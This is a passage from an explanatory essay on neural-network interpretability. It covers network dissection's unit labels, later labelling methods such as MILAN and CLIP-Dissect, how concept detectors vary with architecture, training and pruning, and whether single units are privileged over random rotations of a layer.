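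where *n* is the number of sampled inputs in which the unit is active, the concept is present, or both. At δ = 0.05, going from one candidate to 1,197 widens the margin by a factor of 1.7. With an *n* of 1,000, the margin is 0.07, which is wider than the cut-off of 0.04 is high. This is a worst-case guarantee, and typical errors should be much smaller. But it would be a mistake to take comfort from the millions of pixels in Broden. Neighbouring pixels are far from independent, so the effective sample size is closer to the number of images.

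### Do people agree with the labels?

Bau and colleagues used Mechanical Turk to check network dissection's labels for units in the version of AlexNet trained to recognise scenes. They compared the labels with the descriptions that people had written for the same units in the earlier study of that network. They included only "interpretable" units, meaning those whose human-written description new raters had accepted.

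For each of these units, raters saw 15 images with the most active regions highlighted and voted on whether a given word or short phrase described most of those regions. Zhou and colleagues explain that the human and automatic labels appeared in random order and that raters did not know which were which.

| Layer | Interpretable units | Human descriptions accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
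| conv1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| conv2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| conv3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| conv4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| conv5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

The automatic labels did worst in the first layer, where Broden's colours and textures include a good name for only a minority of the units. They also did poorly on texture units in conv5, where raters accepted 39 percent of the automatic labels and 96 percent of the human ones. For object units the figures were 75 and 90 percent, and for the 21 scene units the automatic labels did slightly better than the human ones, at 86 and 81 percent. Some disagreements are understandable. For example, one unit that people called a window detector was automatically labelled "chequered", and another was labelled "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines".

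The gap between people and the algorithm is probably smaller than the table suggests, because the comparison included only units whose human descriptions raters had already accepted once, which favours the human labels. The 71 percent applies only to these 194 units. It corresponds to about 138 units, or 54 percent of the 256 in the layer. Raters did not judge automatic labels for the 62 excluded units.

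Like the raters in the earlier searches, these raters saw only each unit's strongest responses, so they could label a unit a lamp unit even if it didn't respond to most lamps. Missed lamps lower a unit's IoU, but a unit can miss a great many and still score above the 0.04 threshold.

### The 2020 version

In *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020), Bau, Zhu and colleagues replaced the human labels with the output of a segmentation network, which was trained on labelled scenes and marks the pixels of each concept in any image. According to their project page, this lets them dissect a network using the kind of images it was trained on, and even images that a network has generated, for which no human labels exist.

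The new list has 1,825 concepts, covering objects, parts, materials and colours but no longer scenes or textures. Most of the growth comes from parts. The researchers divided each object into top, bottom, left and right halves and treated each half as a concept. With 335 objects, these halves would account for 1,340 of the 1,452 parts.

A unit now counts as active on its top 1 percent of positions instead of its top 0.5 percent, but the IoU cut-off is still 0.04, so the test is easier to pass. In the lamp example, only 11.5 percent of the active area would have to lie on lamps, compared with 19 percent before. Because of this change and the longer list of labels, the numbers of detectors under the two versions are not directly comparable.

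The segmentation network also makes mistakes. Its average IoU with human labels is 23.4 percent for objects, 28.8 percent for parts and 54.2 percent for materials. These errors will usually lower a unit's score, since even a unit that marked real lamps perfectly would disagree with a reference that marked them badly. The errors could also raise a score, because both networks learned from photographs of scenes and might mistake the same shiny objects for lamps, which the method would count as agreement. Separating the two effects requires human labels.

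A unit can have a low IoU with a concept and still be useful for recognizing it. One unit in the 2020 study had an IoU of only 0.09 with airplanes, but a threshold on its highest activation distinguished ImageNet's airplanes from other objects with 85.6 percent accuracy, with both groups weighted equally. Outlining an airplane is much harder than detecting that an image contains one.

### Labels without a fixed list

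Both versions can only give a unit a name from a list made in advance. *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features (2022)* introduced MILAN, which instead writes a phrase describing each unit. Its developers showed people the 15 images that activated a unit most strongly, with the active regions marked, and asked what the regions had in common. Three people described each of about 20,000 units in seven networks.

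The developers then trained one model to estimate *p*(*d* | *E*), the probability that a person would use the description *d* for a set of regions *E*. A second model estimates *p*(*d*), the probability that a person would use that description for any unit at all. MILAN generates 50 candidate phrases and picks the one with the highest value of

log *p*(*d* | *E*) − 0.2 log *p*(*d*)

The second term raises the score of phrases that people rarely use. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.10 for a certain set of regions and 0.05 in general, while "dog faces" has probabilities of 0.08 and 0.001. "Animals" is the more likely description of the regions, but "dog faces" scores higher, at −1.14 compared with −1.70 for "animals".

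MILAN's phrases were closer to human descriptions than network dissection's labels were. On four networks left out of MILAN's training, MILAN scored between 0.31 and 0.38 on BERTScore, a measure of how similar two texts are in meaning, and network dissection scored between 0.21 and 0.25. The comparison gave MILAN an advantage because it had learned from the same kind of phrases that served as the standard. MILAN also mistakenly described brass instruments as noodle dishes, and it left out the cupcakes when describing a unit that responded to dog faces and cupcakes.

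*CLIP-Dissect* (Oikarinen and Weng, 2022) needs neither labelled images nor human descriptions. It uses CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and texts to represent matching images and texts as similar lists of numbers. CLIP-Dissect computes how well each of 20,000 common English words matches each test image, then averages the unit's activation map for each image into one number. It labels the unit with the word whose matches across the images best fit the unit's activations, giving the most weight to images that activate the unit strongly.

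Averaging the map discards the location of the response. If a photograph shows a lamp on a table, network dissection can use the active region to tell which of the two the unit responded to, but CLIP-Dissect cannot. CLIP-Dissect still did better when Oikarinen and Weng tested both methods on units whose correct names are known, the output units of a scene network. They used only the 267 units whose class names were in Broden, and gave both methods the same images and the same list of concepts, which included every correct name. CLIP-Dissect gave the exact name for 58.1 percent of the units and network dissection for 43.8 percent. Many of the wrong names were probably close in meaning, and network dissection had no map to work with because output units produce one number per image.

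### Testing the labels

An open vocabulary makes a wrong label harder to notice, because a fluent phrase can sound right whatever the unit does. Much of the work of 2025 and 2026 has therefore gone into testing labels, and network dissection's basic measure, IoU, has held up fairly well. It was one of five measures out of 18 to pass both sanity checks in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*. Its score drops when a concept loses half of its correct labels and when it gains about as many false labels as it has correct ones. On units with known functions, however, correlation identified the right labels more reliably than IoU, probably because turning activations into "active" or "not active" discards information.

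The labels have done less well. Before their human study, Oikarinen and colleagues screened the methods automatically, using a model to determine whether each concept was present in an image. On one convolutional network trained on ImageNet, the average correlation between a concept's presence and the unit's activation was 0.19 for CLIP-Dissect, 0.12 for network dissection and 0.09 for MILAN. They left the last two out of the human study. Network dissection scored low partly because Broden lacks most of the animal species that ImageNet networks learn to distinguish, and the researchers thought that it might do better on scene networks or in earlier layers.

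Network dissection's labels are more stable than CLIP-Dissect's, although stable labels can still be wrong. Yan and colleagues drew 100 random resamples of the test images and labelled the same units each time. Network dissection's labels changed less and were more concrete, while CLIP-Dissect sometimes produced words such as "fostering" and "bibliographic". Yan and colleagues suggest that using location makes the labels more stable.

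Newer methods try to avoid labels that only happen to fit the images that activate a unit most. In *Contrastive Semantic Projection*, Bouanani, Berend and colleagues (2026) add similar images that barely activate the unit. If the top images all show dogs on grass, and dogs on a carpet barely activate the unit, "dog" is a poor label. They found that showing these contrasting images to a model that writes candidate labels made the labels more specific and accurate. *LINE* (2026) uses a language model to revise labels over several rounds, without training.

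Ji, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Select, Hypothesize and Verify*, tested labels by giving each one to an image generator and counting how many of the resulting pictures activated the unit more strongly than 99 percent of ordinary test images did. In the last hidden layer of a network trained on ImageNet, the average was 45 percent for network dissection's labels, 46 percent for MILAN's and 55 to 58 percent for CLIP-Dissect's. An arbitrary test image would pass about 1 percent of the time, so the labels clearly carry some information about what activates the units, but more than half of the pictures generated from network dissection's and MILAN's labels did not pass. Ji and colleagues' own method reached 73 percent, or 86 percent after it discarded labels that scored below average on this same test.

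Generated pictures can reveal that a label is too broad, but they are poor at revealing that one is too narrow. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* had warned of this weakness in tests of this kind. If a unit responds to all dogs but is labeled "black poodle", every picture of a black poodle will activate it and the label will get a perfect score.

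## Which concepts do units detect, and what does training change?

Network dissection's labels are rough, but the method tests every network the same way, so researchers can use it to compare layers, architectures and kinds of training. In trained networks, units in early layers mostly detect colours and textures, and units in late layers mostly detect objects. Which objects they detect depends heavily on the task the network learned.

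### From colours to objects

Zhou and colleagues sorted the human descriptions of units in the scene-trained AlexNet by kind of concept, counting only those that raters had accepted.

| Layer | Colour | Texture | Material | Part | Object | Scene |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| conv1 | 36 | 19 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| conv2 | 45 | 53 | 2 | 0 | 22 | 4 |
| conv3 | 44 | 64 | 2 | 13 | 109 | 15 |
| conv4 | 19 | 72 | 9 | 17 | 127 | 14 |
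| conv5 | 12 | 23 | 8 | 16 | 114 | 21 |

In conv1, 55 of the 57 units detect a colour or a texture. In conv5, only 35 of 194 do.

The jump in objects at conv3 is probably less impressive than it looks. Bau and colleagues' lab, MIT CSAIL, has put the automatic labels for this layer online. They include nine grass units and seven tree units. Broden counts grass and trees as objects, but a unit might match either one fairly well just by responding to green areas with a fine texture.

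VGG-16, a network with 13 convolutional layers, shows a similar trend near its output. In their 2020 study, Bau and colleagues dissected a version trained to recognise 365 kinds of scene. The 512 units of its last convolutional layer, conv5_3, match 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Two layers earlier, the units of conv5_1 match only 28 objects but 25 parts, the most parts of any layer. Conv5_3 still covers a much larger share of the colours on the 2020 list (8 of 11) than of the objects (51 of 335).

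A unit's label also depends on how many of its activations are counted. Network dissection normally counts the top 0.5 percent. When Zhou and colleagues varied this share from 0.25 to 4 percent, more units were labelled as colours and textures at the larger shares. One unit matched paintings at 0.5 percent and another matched horses, but both matched "brown" best when weaker activations were included. So a unit in a late layer may respond specifically to horses only when it is most active, and to brown things in general the rest of the time.

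### An airplane detector without airplane labels

Unit 150 of conv5_3, the airplane unit with an IoU of only 0.09, is the best-documented detector in VGG-16. It came to respond to airplanes even though the network's training labels named only scenes. Five of those scenes relate to aviation (airfield, airport terminal, hangar, landing deck and runway), but photographs of them do not always contain an airplane, and the labels did not indicate which ones did.

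Bau and colleagues then tried the unit on photographs from ImageNet, which the network was not trained on. Two of ImageNet's 1,000 classes are airplanes, "airliner" and "warplane". The researchers classified a photograph as an airplane if the highest value in the unit's activation map exceeded 23.4. With airplanes and other objects weighted equally, this rule was right 85.6 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

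This is good evidence that the unit carries information about airplanes and not merely about airfields, because ImageNet's photographs each centre on one object and come from a different collection. It is much weaker evidence for a grandmother cell. Suppose the rule is right 85.6 percent of the time both for photographs with airplanes and for those without. Among 100,000 photographs spread evenly over ImageNet's classes, 200 show airplanes. The unit would pass the threshold for about 171 of them and for about 14,400 photographs of other things, so only about one in 85 of its responses would be to an airplane. A higher threshold would remove many of these false alarms but miss more airplanes.

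Unit 150 is not the network's only airplane unit either. Several concepts, including "airplane" and "head", match more than one unit in the layer. A unit labeled "airplane" can also have a simpler preference. Bau and colleagues' project page shows a unit from another network, GoogLeNet, with an IoU of 0.144 for airplanes, and Zhou and colleagues mention that this unit responds to white ellipsoids as well as to jets.

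### Which networks have the most detectors?

Zhou and colleagues compared AlexNet with four later, deeper architectures. ResNet had the most unique detectors in its last convolutional layer, followed by DenseNet, VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. The researchers concluded that deeper networks seem to be more interpretable.

The ResNet they tested is wider than AlexNet as well as deeper. Its last layer has 2,048 units, eight times as many as AlexNet's. *Quantifying Interpretations of Deep Visual Representations*, by Zhou, Bau and Torralba, gives exact counts of the object detectors in both.

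| Network | Trained on | Units that detect an object | Different objects detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet (256 units) | ImageNet | 49 | 21 |
| AlexNet (256 units) | Places | 81 | 40 |
| ResNet (2,048 units) | ImageNet | 858 | 75 |
| ResNet (2,048 units) | Places | 774 | 84 |

The scene-trained ResNet has eight times as many units as the scene-trained AlexNet but detects only about twice as many objects. Most of its extra detectors duplicate one another. It has about nine units for each object it detects, compared with two in AlexNet. When Zhou and colleagues divided the number of unique detectors by the number of units, VGG scored highest. They chose the raw count of unique detectors as their main measure because it reflects how many different concepts a network detects, but they acknowledged that it may favour large networks.

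Objects with more detectors don't seem to have better ones. Across the objects that ResNet detects, the correlation between an object's number of detectors and their average IoU was only 0.08.

The scene networks detect more different objects than the object networks do, which is consistent with the earlier study with human raters. Zhou and colleagues think this is because a scene contains several objects, so detecting many of them helps a network recognize the scene. Dogs are the most common object among the ImageNet networks' detectors. Among the scene networks' detectors, the most common object is water in AlexNet and airplanes in ResNet.

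### Learning without labels

Self-supervised networks learn from tasks that need no human labels, such as restoring colour to a grey photograph, reassembling a picture cut into pieces, or predicting the sound that goes with a video frame. Zhou and colleagues dissected 12 such networks, all but one of which used AlexNet's architecture or a similar one. These networks had many texture detectors but few object detectors, and none had nearly as many detectors in total as networks trained on ImageNet or Places.

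In MIT CSAIL's list for the network trained on sound, 48 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer are concept detectors, and they cover 21 concepts. Two of them detect cars and two detect heads, but at least eight detect the texture "banded". The list for a network that learned by moving has 60 detectors for 16 concepts, and at least ten of them are for "lined". The list for a network that learned to predict the camera's motion has 37 detectors for 13 concepts, and nine of them are for "veined" and two for "ball pit". By comparison, a scene-trained AlexNet can cover more than 60 concepts with about 100 detectors.

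Zhou and colleagues suggest that units come to represent whatever the task requires. Cars and people make characteristic sounds, so detecting them helps a network predict sounds, while texture may be enough for colouring a photograph. This is plausible, but they fitted the explanation to each network after seeing its detectors. Their clearest example, the near absence of colour detectors in the colouring network, doesn't need this explanation, because that network receives only grey images.

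Captions provide richer supervision. Zhou and colleagues trained a smaller ResNet from scratch to supply features to a second network that wrote captions. Each training photograph had five human captions. Many object detectors emerged, which fits the earlier pattern because captions tend to name the objects in a picture.

However, networks can also develop units for objects without labels. In the 2020 study, Bau and colleagues dissected a generative adversarial network, which learns to produce realistic pictures from random numbers, after training it on unlabelled photographs of kitchens. One of its middle layers had units matching 19 objects, 41 parts, 1 material and 6 colours in the pictures it produced, including separate units for things like ovens and chairs. These units don't detect anything in the usual sense, since they become active before the picture exists. Whether a network develops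 units for objects seems to depend on whether representing objects helps with its task, as it evidently does when drawing a convincing kitchen.

Zhou and colleagues also tested whether networks with more detectors learn more useful features. They trained linear classifiers on the last convolutional layer of each network, using new collections of images, and found that accuracy rose with the number of unique object detectors. But the networks fell into two clusters, with supervised networks high on both measures and self-supervised networks low on both, so the correlation may only mean that training with labels improves both. The ResNet trained on ImageNet had the best features for recognising human actions, even though it has fewer unique object detectors than the ResNet trained on Places.

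### How detectors appear during training

To see when detectors emerge, Zhou and colleagues dissected snapshots of AlexNet taken as it learned to recognise scenes. Object and part detectors began to appear in conv5 after about 10,000 iterations of 256 images each. That is about 2.6 million images, or slightly more than one pass through the training set. Normal training ended at 300,000 iterations, but the researchers continued well beyond that.

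In MIT CSAIL's list for iteration 12,164, 88 of the 256 units in conv5 already passed as detectors, but they covered only 29 concepts. Grass and snowy mountains had ten units each, and sky and the texture "banded" had nine each, so these four concepts accounted for 38 of the 88 detectors. By iteration 1,200,818 the number of detectors had grown only to 102, but they covered 64 concepts. At iteration 2,400,818 there were 99 detectors for 61 concepts. After the first few percent of normal training, the network gained few additional detectors, and the main change was that its detectors became more varied.

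An even earlier snapshot shows why Bau and colleagues count unique concepts. According to MIT CSAIL's list, 166 of the 384 units in conv4 (43 percent) counted as detectors after only 1,108 iterations. They covered 20 concepts, and at least 19 of the units detected grass, with IoU scores of about 0.10 to 0.14. Judged by the number of detectors alone, this barely trained layer would seem more interpretable than conv5 ever became.

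Some units settle on a concept early and keep it. Unit 138 of conv5 detected snowy mountains by iteration 2,446. Its IoU for that scene was 0.12 at iteration 12,164, and by the last snapshot its label was "mountain", with an IoU of 0.14. Other units change concepts during training. Units 74 and 108 both began as road detectors, but unit 74 later detected cars and unit 108 airplanes. Unit 74 switched first. At iteration 12,164 it detected cars with an IoU of 0.09, which later rose to 0.19, while unit 108 still detected roads.

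Cars are usually on roads, and airplanes are often on runways, so these units seem to narrow from detecting a setting to detecting an object found in it. Zhou and colleagues found no sign that units move through categories in order, such as from detecting textures to detecting objects. The road units are consistent with this, because Broden classes roads as objects.

### Retraining on a new task

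Fine-tuning trains an already trained network further on a different task. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned one AlexNet from ImageNet's objects to scenes, and another from scenes to objects. Slightly more than half of the 256 units in conv5 kept their concept in each case, 139 in the first network and 135 in the second.

In the network retrained from recognizing objects to recognizing scenes, unit 15 first detected white dogs, then matched "white" and "crystalline" for a while, and finally detected waterfalls. Two other dog units came to detect horses and cows, which appear in scenes such as pastures and corrals. In the network retrained from scenes to objects, several units became dog detectors.

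Zhou and colleagues compared the old and new concepts of the 117 units that changed in the network retrained on scenes. The two concepts had similar shapes for 47 units, similar textures for 31 and similar colours for 18. Only 13 units moved to a similar type of object, and 8 showed no clear pattern. Most of the units therefore moved to a concept that looked similar rather than one related in meaning. Unit 15 moved from white dogs to waterfalls, which have little in common except that both are pale and textured. If it had represented dogs as such, one would expect it to move to another animal. It more likely responded to a visual pattern for which "dog" was the best available name while the network was learning from ImageNet.

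### Width, dropout and batch normalisation

ResNet's advantage might come from having more units, so Bau and colleagues also widened AlexNet. They increased conv5 from 256 to 768 units, removed the fully connected layers and connected the average of each activation map directly to the output. Scene recognition accuracy fell by about half a percentage point, but the number of unique detectors rose considerably. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 and then 2,048 units, added few new concepts.

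They suggested that this ceiling exists because AlexNet may be unable to separate more concepts, or because further concepts may not help it recognise scenes. Broden could also contribute, since a wider layer might detect more things that Broden doesn't label. The first gain may not be due to the added units alone, because the researchers removed the fully connected layers at the same time. In a related experiment, Zhou and colleagues also tripled the width of the other convolutional layers, except the first, and found more unique detectors in every widened layer.

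Dropout sets a random selection of units to zero at each step of training, which discourages the network from relying on any one of them. When the researchers trained AlexNet without it, the network had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, and its accuracy fell from 50.0 to 49.2 percent. AlexNet applies dropout only in its fully connected layers, so the units in conv5 were never switched off themselves. This may be why dropout did not reduce the number of object detectors there by pushing the network to spread each concept over many units.

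Batch normalisation rescales each unit's activations during training so that they have a similar average and spread over each batch of images. It raised AlexNet's accuracy slightly, to 50.5 percent, but greatly reduced the number of detectors. Chance is unlikely to explain the drop, because three networks that differed from the original AlexNet only in their random starting weights had about as many detectors as the original.

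Bau and colleagues suggest that without batch normalisation, a layer's units differ in scale, which may make it hard for training to exchange one set of axes for another. Batch normalisation puts the units on a similar scale, so training can rotate the axes more freely, and a concept that would have lined up with one unit may end up spread over several. They presented this as an intuition and did not test it. This also cannot be the full explanation, because ResNet and DenseNet use batch normalisation throughout and still have the most unique detectors of the five architectures.

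### Removing most of the weights

Trained networks contain many more weights than they need, and pruning removes the surplus. In *Dissecting Pruned Neural Networks*, Frankle and Bau (2019) asked how pruning affects the detectors. It might reveal more of them if the extra weights obscure concepts the network has learned, or destroy some if the network needs the spare capacity to keep concepts separate.

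They used a 50-layer ResNet trained on ImageNet and repeated the experiment from three random starting points. In each round they removed 20 percent of the remaining weights, reset the rest to their values from early in training, and retrained the network. This removes connections but leaves the number of units unchanged. A unit counted as a detector if its IoU exceeded 0.05, a slightly stricter threshold than the usual 0.04.

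Neither prediction held. The number of detectors and the number of concepts they covered stayed about the same until only 16.8 percent of the weights remained, then declined gradually. Accuracy began to fall at about the same point. In the run broken down by category, objects and scenes were more likely to disappear than simpler concepts.

Individual units were less stable than the totals. After Frankle and Bau removed 89 percent of the weights, nearly 80 percent of the original detectors were still detectors, and about 70 percent of those still detected the same concept. About 56 percent of the original detectors therefore kept their concept. That is high for networks retrained almost from the beginning, and it suggests that a unit's weights early in training strongly influence what it will detect. They did not remove whole units, and doing so might have had a different effect.

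### How much do the detectors cover?

Timo Freiesleben, a philosopher of science, finds these results unimpressive. Freiesleben (2023), in *Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts*, accepts that networks may learn human concepts but doubts that single units represent them. Even in ResNet, he writes, only a small fraction of units have an IoU above 4 percent with any concept, and only about a quarter of the concepts on the list match any unit. As many as 37 units match "airplane". He adds that the best examples reach an IoU of only 30 percent. (In the slides for a talk, Bau and colleagues showed a DenseNet unit at 32.7 percent.)

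Freiesleben's claim about units is hard to reconcile with the published counts. In the ResNet trained on scenes, 774 of 2,048 units (38 percent) pass as object detectors, and in the one trained on ImageNet, 42 percent do. Units that detect textures, parts or scenes would add to these counts. Most units may still fail, but more than a third is not a small fraction. The 37 airplane units are also weaker evidence than he suggests, since even Lettvin's story allowed for thousands of cells per person.

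The claim about concepts is stronger. The scene-trained ResNet detects only 84 of the 584 objects in Broden, or 14 percent. In VGG-16, units in the last convolutional layer match 93 of the 1,825 concepts on the 2020 list, or about 5 percent, although most of that list consists of halves of objects, which a network may have little use for.

Some units fail because Broden's list of concepts is fixed, though they may still detect something definite. Zhou and colleagues give the examples of a unit for the corner of a room, which has no label, and a unit for the leg of a wooden stool, which is so much narrower than "chair" that the IoU would be low. The fixed list doesn't explain why so many concepts that are in Broden have no unit.

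Some of those gaps come from the method, which gives each unit only one label and cannot match concepts that cover a large part of the images. Comparisons limited to the last convolutional layer also leave out colours and textures that earlier layers detect. Other concepts may not help the network recognise scenes. A layer could also represent a concept through several units together, none of which matches it well alone. Zhou and colleagues acknowledged that network dissection cannot find such groups.

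## Are single units special, or would any direction in the layer do as well?

Network dissection matches concepts only to single units. If random directions in a layer's space, which mix many units, matched concepts equally well, there would be no reason to look for grandmother cells among the units. Researchers have tested this by replacing a layer's units with random mixtures and counting the concept detectors again. They have also checked whether separately trained networks, and brains, end up with similar units.

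### A claim based on top images

Doubt about whether single units are special goes back to *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013). At the time, researchers interpreted a unit by looking at the images that activated it most. If φ(*x*) is the list of a layer's activations for image *x*, and *e* is a list with a 1 for the chosen unit and a 0 for every other, these are the images with the highest φ(*x*)·*e*. Szegedy and colleagues replaced *e* with a list of random numbers, *v*, and looked for the images with the highest φ(*x*)·*v*.

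The researchers first tested a convolutional network trained on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The images that activated one unit most strongly were 0s, 5s and 6s, which share a rounded lower stroke, and those for another were nearly all 2s. The random directions produced sets that looked just as orderly, including one made up almost entirely of 5s. When the researchers repeated the comparison with AlexNet and ImageNet's photographs, the sets again looked meaningful for both units and random directions. They concluded that the meaning is in the space as a whole and not in the individual units. They saw a parallel in word vectors, the lists of numbers that some language software uses to represent words. Those lists are stable only up to a rotation, so their individual numbers are unlikely to mean anything.

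This is weak evidence for such a broad claim, because Szegedy and colleagues judged a few rows of pictures by eye and gave no scores. Almost any direction would probably also produce orderly rows. A trained layer gives similar images similar activations, so these images have similar values of φ(*x*)·*v* whatever *v* is and tend to end up near each other in the ranking. Szegedy and colleagues acknowledged that looking at top images doesn't explain how a network behaves on other images.

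### The two hypotheses

Bau and colleagues compared two hypotheses about why single units match concepts. Their default hypothesis was that almost any direction in the space would match a concept, so units do too. The alternative was that such matches are unusual, and units match concepts because training has converged on a special set of axes.

Replacing the units with random axes can test whether the units' own axes are special. If they are, the number of matched concepts should fall. If concepts instead turn up in most directions, the new axes should match about as many concepts as the units did, though different ones.

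Suppose a layer has two units. Unit A outputs 10 when a lamp is present and 0 otherwise, and unit B does the same for wheels. On a graph with A along one axis and B along the other, rotating both axes by 45 degrees replaces them with (A + B)/√2 and (B − A)/√2.

| Image patch | Unit A | Unit B | First new axis | Second new axis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither object | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Lamp | 10 | 0 | 7.1 | −7.1 |
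| Wheel | 0 | 10 | 7.1 | 7.1 |
| Lamp and wheel | 10 | 10 | 14.1 | 0 |

Rotating the axes loses no information. The lamp and the wheel are 14.1 apart before and after, and subtracting the second new value from the first and dividing by √2 gives A back. But neither new axis picks out lamps or wheels. The first gives a lamp and a wheel the same value, and the second drops to zero for a wheel when there is a lamp next to it. If the four patches are equally common, each original unit can reach an IoU of 1 with its object, while the highest IoU either new axis can reach with either object, at any threshold, is 0.67.

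### Rotating 256 units

Bau and colleagues applied a random rotation, *Q*, to the activations of the 256 units of conv5 in the AlexNet trained on scenes. To make *Q*, they filled a 256-by-256 table with random numbers, then adjusted its columns one at a time until each had a length of 1 and was perpendicular to all the others. This procedure makes every possible rotation equally likely. At each position in an image, they multiplied the 256 activations by *Q* to get 256 new values, each a weighted sum of all the old ones. They then dissected the new values as if they had come from units.

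With 256 units, the mixing is far more thorough than with two. The squared weights in each new axis add up to 1, so a typical weight is about 1/16 in size. Suppose the lamp unit's activation is 100 and every other unit's is about 10. The lamp unit then shifts the value on a typical new axis up or down by about 6, while the other 255 units together shift it by about 10. This makes the lamp hard to detect on a typical axis, although the layer as a whole still fully represents it.

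The rotated layer is as useful as the original. Multiplying its output by the transposed matrix *Q*ᵀ exactly undoes *Q*, so the rest of the network then gives the original answer for every image.

The number of unique detectors fell by 80 percent. The scene-trained AlexNet can have more than 60, so a fall of that size would leave about a dozen.

Bau and colleagues also tried partial rotations, *Q*^α, where α runs from 0 (no rotation) to 1 (the full rotation). Any rotation in 256 dimensions consists of rotations in up to 128 separate planes, each by its own angle, and *Q*^α multiplies each angle by α. In the two-unit example, half the rotation is 22.5 degrees. A lamp then has the values 9.2 and −3.8, so the first axis still responds mostly to lamps. In AlexNet, the number of unique detectors declined as α increased, as one would expect if each step away from the units' axes mixed the concepts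 a little more.

The first result came from one network. In the longer version of the study, Zhou and colleagues repeated the full rotation ten times on each of two AlexNets, one trained on Places365, a later collection of scenes, and the other on ImageNet. Both networks lost many of their detectors. The scene network lost more, which they attributed to its having more detectors before the rotation.

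They also tested whether ordinary training can make use of a rotated layer, since the fact that *Q* can be undone shows only that some network could. They took an AlexNet that classified scenes with 50.3 percent accuracy and froze everything up to the pooling step after conv5. They then reset the three fully connected layers and retrained them, once on the original activations and once on randomly rotated ones. Accuracy rose to 51.9 percent without the rotation and 51.7 percent with it.

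The near tie is not surprising, since the weighted sums in fc6 can cancel the rotation. It shows that the later layers don't depend on concepts lining up with single units. A network can therefore keep its accuracy while losing most of its concept detectors, and Bau and colleagues concluded that researchers have to measure the two separately.

### What the lost detectors prove

The rotation test is strong evidence against the claim that units and random mixtures are equivalent, at least in the convolutional layer where Bau's group ran it. It also explains how Szegedy and colleagues could have reached their conclusion. For five concepts, Zhou and colleagues compared the best single unit with the best axis of a randomly rotated layer. For most of the concepts, the unit had a higher IoU and more consistent top images. For heads, the rotated axis also had very consistent top images, so anyone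 judging by those alone would have taken both for head detectors. Only the IoU, calculated over the whole dataset, showed that the rotated axis was a worse match.

The 80 percent fall is in the number of concepts above a cut-off, and a small drop in the scores can cause a large fall in such a count. For example, suppose a layer detects 60 concepts, 48 of them with IoU scores between 0.04 and 0.06. If rotation lowered every score by a third, those 48 would all fail and the count would drop by 80 percent, even though each axis still matched its concept two-thirds as well as before. The real scores may not have been distributed like this, but the count alone can't rule it out. The remaining detectors aren't necessarily meaningful either, because an axis compared with 1,197 labels can pass by luck.

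Bau has remarked that neural networks approximate a grandmother neuron. The rotation test can support only part of this claim, because it addresses just one of the four requirements for a unit that stands for lamps, the one about axes. A unit could lose its match under rotation and still miss most lamps, respond to many other things or contribute nothing to the network's output. Testing the last possibility requires ablating the unit, and random directions as well.

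The test also doesn't show that each unit responds to only one concept, because network dissection keeps only a unit's best label. If a unit responds to both lamps and dog faces, and its label is "lamp", a random rotation will weaken its match with lamps just as it would for a unit that responds to lamps alone. As de Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026) point out in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, a unit can respond to several unrelated things and still favour one of them more than a random mixture of units would.

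A random axis is also a low bar. In a space of 256 dimensions, nearly all directions are far from any given unit. When a random rotation replaces the units, the new axis closest to the lamp unit will typically be about 80 degrees away from it, and 90 degrees would mean no relation at all. Ten rotations try 2,560 directions, a minute sample of those available, so a mixture that matches lamps much better than any unit could easily exist without turning up among them. (Researchers who train a mixture to match a concept do find better ones.)

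*Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (2018) words the finding more carefully, describing units as matching concepts more closely than random directions do. The rotation test can't establish more than that. The phrase "approximate a grandmother neuron" is defensible if it means that training pushes concepts towards single units, but the rotation test doesn't support it if it means that concepts end up close to being represented by single units.

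### Why training would favour the units' own axes

In a network without activation functions, single units would be no more special than any other direction in the layer. An activation function is the step that follows each weighted sum, such as replacing negative values with zero. *On Privileged and Convergent Bases in Neural Network Representations* (2023) considers a two-layer network without this step. Its output is *W*₂*W*₁*x*, where *x* is the input and *W*₁ and *W*₂ are the weights of the first and second layers. For any rotation *Q*, changing the weights to *QW*₁ and *W*₂*Q*ᵀ rotates the values between the two layers but leaves the output the same, because the two rotations cancel. The network would therefore do the task equally well with any set of axes for those values.

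An activation function breaks this symmetry because it acts on each unit separately. In the two-unit example, a lamp has the values 10 and 0 on the original axes, and replacing negative values with zero changes nothing. On the rotated axes, the lamp has the values 7.1 and −7.1, and the same step turns them into 7.1 and 0. Rotating back now gives 5 and 5, which describes something halfway between a lamp and a wheel. The order of the two operations matters, so a later layer can no longer undo the rotation. (The scene network in the retraining control escaped this problem because its rotation came after the activation function.)

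*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) calls axes of this kind a privileged basis, meaning that features are more likely to line up with them than with other directions, though in the paper's own models the features often don't.

In ordinary networks, the activation function acts along the units' axes, so observation alone can't show whether activations gather there because of the function or the units. In *The Spotlight Resonance Method*, Bird (2025) separated the two by designing activation functions that act along mixtures of units. The networks were small autoencoders without convolutions, trained on handwritten digits or small photographs. Bird studied the middle layer and left out the activation function immediately before it, so if activations still gathered around certain axes, training must have set the earlier weights to put them there.

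Bird's method rotates a cone, with its tip at the origin, through a full circle in the plane of two axes and records the fraction of images whose activations fall inside it. If the activations gather around the axes, this fraction peaks each time the cone points along one and drops in between. In the main example, the cone reached about 26 degrees to either side of its centre line. Before training, hardly any images had activations inside it. After training, the fraction rose as the cone approached each of the activation function's axes and fell as it moved away. In another of the networks, rotating the cone between random axes gave no signal, and rotating it between the units' own axes gave only one small peak, which Bird considered insignificant.

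This is good causal evidence that activation functions can pull activations towards their own axes, and that units are special only because activation functions usually act on them. It is less certain how much of the alignment in AlexNet has this cause. Bird removed other possible influences, such as normalisation and regularisation. Real networks have these influences, which may favour axes of their own or blur the existing ones. Bau's group suspected that batch normalisation blurs them.

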